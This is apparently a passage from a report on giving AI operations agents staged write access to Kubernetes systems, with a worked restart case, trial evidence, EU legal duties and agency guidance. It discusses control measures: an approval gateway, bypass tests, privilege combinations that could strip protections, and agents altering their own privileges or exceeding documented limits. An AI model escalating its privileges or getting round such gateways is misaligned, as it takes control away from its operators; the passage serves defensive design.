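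The last two stages can use the same Kubernetes permissions, since they differ only in whether a person has to approve changes. A list of permissions therefore doesn't show how much freedom an agent has, so a reviewer also needs to inspect the gateway's approval rules.

### Granting one action on one target

"The agent has write access" is too broad a statement to test. A company should instead grant each action on each target separately, as in this example for one agent:

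| Action | `storefront` (stateless) | `checkout` | Orders database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Alone | With approval | Propose |
| Add up to four pods | Alone | With approval | Not allowed |
| Return to the previous version | With approval | With approval | Propose |
| Delete its storage | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not allowed |

A company with 40 services and ten kinds of repair would have 400 combinations, too many to gather separate evidence for each. Much of the evidence can be shared. A test that the agent can't bypass the gateway covers every service behind it, but each service needs its own test of how a restart affects customers. Most combinations can also stay at the proposal stage until someone has a good reason to move them.

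Before adding an action, the reviewer should check how it combines with the actions the agent can already take. An agent that can evict pods but can't edit disruption budgets has to leave some pods running. If it later gains permission to edit the budgets, it can remove that protection and then evict every pod.

### A worked case: restarting `storefront` at night

Suppose a service called `storefront` displays a shop's product pages and runs as 12 identical pods. A bug makes its memory use keep growing, and every few days it becomes slow. A restart fixes this for a while. The company wants its agent to restart the service at night without waking anyone.

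It should first ask whether this needs an agent. Kubernetes can restart a program that fails a health check, and a timer could restart this one every night. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber-security agencies, advises organisations to consider such alternatives for repetitive tasks because they may carry less risk. An agent is justified only if the decision takes some judgment. Deciding when to restart `storefront` does, because it is also slow when its database is overloaded. A restart then adds to the load, since every new pod reloads its product data from that database.

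#### The permission

The company writes down exactly what it is granting:

- **Action:** replace the pods one at a time, by eviction.
- **Target:** `storefront` in the production namespace `shop`.
- **Conditions:** memory use is above 90%, the database is healthy, all 12 pods are ready at the start, and no release is under way.
- **Limits:** one full restart every six hours, and an immediate stop if errors rise after any pod.

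The agent's Kubernetes role can't enforce all of this. Pod names change with every restart, so the role has to allow eviction of any pod in `shop`. The gateway checks that each pod belongs to `storefront` and that the conditions are met.

#### The evidence

An engineer first tests whether `storefront` is stateless by restarting all 12 pods in a copy of production at peak traffic while a test customer shops. The customer stays logged in, the basket keeps its contents, and no requests fail, because each pod finishes its work before stopping.

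A tester then uses the agent's access to try to evict a `checkout` pod, evict two pods at once, and trigger a restart during a release. The gateway blocks each attempt.

Over six months in the approval stage, the agent proposed 42 restarts. Engineers approved 40, all of which worked, and rejected two because the database was overloaded. The relevant error rate is 2 in 42, or about 5%, rather than 0 in 40, because the two rejected restarts would also have run without an approver. The company therefore adds the database check to the gateway and replays both incidents to confirm that the gateway now refuses the restarts.

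The agent then goes through 300 trials with different faults, including overloaded databases and false alarms. None ends in a harmful restart, so the true rate is probably below 1% if the trials resemble production. At 84 proposed restarts a year, that means less than one harmful restart a year.

The company also needs to know how many requests a harmful restart would cause to fail. Suppose the service receives 60 requests a second and the gateway stops the restart after the first pod. If a twelfth of requests fail for two minutes, 600 requests will fail. The company should check this estimate in a trial with an overloaded database, because the database could also slow the other 11 pods. If the estimate holds, the company can probably accept the risk in return for fewer night calls.

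Finally, an engineer revokes the permission halfway through a restart and measures how long the evictions take to stop. An independent reviewer checks the raw logs, and the owner of `storefront` signs.

#### When the permission ends

If a restart doesn't clear the alert, the gateway's circuit breaker sends the next restart to an engineer for approval. The agent also goes back to the approval stage when it gets a new model or tool, and stays there until it passes the tests again.

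A change to the service is harder to notice. Suppose the developers start keeping customers' baskets in each pod's memory. The agent and the gateway work as before, but every restart now empties some baskets. To catch this, the company could run a weekly test that puts an item in a basket, restarts the pod that holds it and checks whether the item is still there.

A person should approve any expansion of an agent's write access, but withdrawal should be automatic. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors similarly recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected, and they want to prevent agents from changing their own privileges.

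### Why this evidence doesn't justify deleting a volume

Suppose the company is pleased with the restarts and wants the same agent to delete unused storage volumes, about 12 a year, to save money. The evidence for `storefront` wouldn't support this, even though the agent and gateway are the same.

The agent has completed 300 trials of restarts but none of deletions. Even 300 deletions without an error would only show that the error rate is probably below 1%. At 12 deletions a year and a 1% error rate, the agent would destroy a volume that somebody needed about once every eight years. The shop can tolerate 600 failed requests a year, but losing its customers' orders once could put it out of business.

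The controls for restarts also work only if the service can recover from the first mistake. The gateway replaces one pod, checks the service's health and stops if something is wrong, and Kubernetes creates a new pod from the template. Kubernetes can't recreate the data on a deleted volume from a template, and a health check might not detect the loss for months if the company uses those records only at the end of the year.

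It would be better to make the agent's action reversible than to collect more evidence that it chooses the right disks. Kubernetes can keep the underlying disk when someone deletes the claim that a program uses to reach it. The agent could propose a volume for removal, and the gateway could take a snapshot and disconnect the disk. If nobody has missed the disk after 90 days (an illustrative period), a person deletes it. The company then has to show that it can reconnect a disk, which is much easier than showing that an agent will never choose the wrong one.

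### What the law requires

#### Financial firms in the EU

The strictest rules on changes apply to banks, insurers and other financial firms under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Its binding technical standards cover all changes to software, hardware, systems and security settings. A rollback or a new memory limit clearly counts as such a change, but it is less certain whether a plain restart does.

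The function that approves a change must be independent of the functions that request and carry it out. This could be a problem for agents that engineers direct through chat, because an engineer on duty who asks for a rollback and then approves the agent's proposal has approved their own request. The firm probably needs a second person to approve the change or a separate emergency procedure.

DORA's standards allow emergency changes, with adequate safeguards, and require the firm to document, reassess and approve them afterwards. A firm might argue that an unattended repair fits this procedure, or that an independent team approved that type of repair in advance. Both arguments seem reasonable, but a firm should ask its supervisor before relying on either.

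Several other duties match safeguards that an agent needs anyway:

- Each change needs a documented purpose, scope and expected outcome, and a procedure for aborting or recovering from it.
- Systems as well as people need unique identification, with the least access that their work requires.
- The firm must withdraw access promptly when it is no longer necessary, and review it at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical or important functions.
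- The firm must prevent combinations of access rights that could be used to get round its controls.

Testing is harder because the rules normally allow production data in test systems only if it is anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised. Exceptions need approval and must be limited to specific tests and periods. A bank that wants to replay old incidents therefore has to remove customers' details from the logs first or obtain an exception.

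Smaller firms under DORA's simplified regime have fewer rules to follow. The European Union's *ICT project and change management* (2024) requires them to record, test, assess, approve and verify all changes in a controlled manner.

In non-binding guidance from December 2025, Germany's regulator, BaFin, treats AI as an ordinary network and information system under DORA, according to PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector*. Malta's regulator, the MFSA, tells firms in *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* to approve changes before they go live and to test their rollback procedures.

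#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that these include AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure. Most operations agents will probably fall outside this category, although the description might seem to cover them.

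The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as automation, service efficiency or performance optimisation. An agent that restarts an online shop fits this exclusion. The exclusion doesn't apply if the system's failure would endanger health and safety, so it might not cover an agent that manages cloud services that hospitals depend on.

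The European Commission's draft guidelines from May are narrower. According to Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines AI systems*, they count only systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. A controller for a data centre's fire alarms would probably qualify, but the hospital example might not. The draft predates the July amendment, so the final version may differ. It also isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

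Companies have time to find out, because the amendment postponed the duties for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Whether or not a system is high-risk, a company that deploys AI must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate it. For an operations agent, that could mean training approvers to read an evidence bundle.

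### What agencies and standards bodies advise

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom is the most cautious of these documents, though it is not legally binding. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. It also recommends putting reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency until standards and testing methods mature.

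Read strictly, this rules out much of what vendors sell. But the same guidance evidently allows some agents to go further, because it recommends increasing access and autonomy in phases and calls for human approval of actions where a mistake would do serious harm. Its examples include system resets and the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. After the tests above, the `storefront` restart could count as low-risk, but deleting a volume could not.

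The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated in July that organisations should start with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's privileges. After an incident with an AI agent in August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to have a person review and approve what their agents do.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list includes attackers redirecting an agent's goal, misuse of legitimate tools, and abuse of identity and privileges (OWASP, 2025). It also includes failures that spread from one agent to others and people trusting an agent too readily, according to Auth0's *OWASP Top 10 agentic applications lessons*.

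"Least agency" is the most useful idea in the OWASP Top 10 for granting access in stages. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 agentic applications* summarises it as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than limiting permissions, because an agent with narrow permissions may still act too freely within them. A company can use the list to check whether its tests have missed a type of risk, but not as a pass mark, because a vendor that claims to "cover the OWASP Top 10" hasn't shown how often its agent does harm.

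The US standards agency NIST plans sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents, based on its general catalogue, SP 800-53. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026), has a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no draft for agents. (NIST renamed the project in October, after an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) Until NIST publishes its controls for agents, vendors can't truthfully claim to comply with them.

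### Who answers for an agent's change

A company can't pass responsibility to a model. Under BaFin's guidance, a financial firm's management body remains accountable for overseeing technology risks from AI, according to Mondaq's *BaFin's expectations for ICT risk management and the use of AI*. The six agencies advise every organisation to define legal accountability and risk ownership in its policies and to assign responsibility for errors clearly.

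If each agent has its own identity, logs show which agent restarted a database, but not which person should have prevented it.

Holding a person responsible for the results of a change they approved is fair only if they had accurate evidence and enough time to read it. If the gateway displayed an old measurement, the team that runs the gateway should answer for the mistake. If the approver had to judge 80 requests in an hour, the manager who arranged the work should answer for it.

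When the agent acts alone, no one approves its changes, so the person who signed the permission should answer for its use. For `storefront`, that person is the service's owner, who must be able to withdraw the permission at any time without asking the team that built the agent. If the owner changes jobs, the permission should return to the approval stage until a successor has read the evidence and signed.

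The vendor's share of responsibility depends largely on the contract. Amazon blamed user error after the Kiro incident, and other vendors may well do the same. A buyer should therefore settle in advance who pays if the product exceeds its documented limits, for example by running a command the vendor had promised to block. If the agent causes an outage while staying within the permissions the buyer gave it, the buyer should expect to bear the cost.
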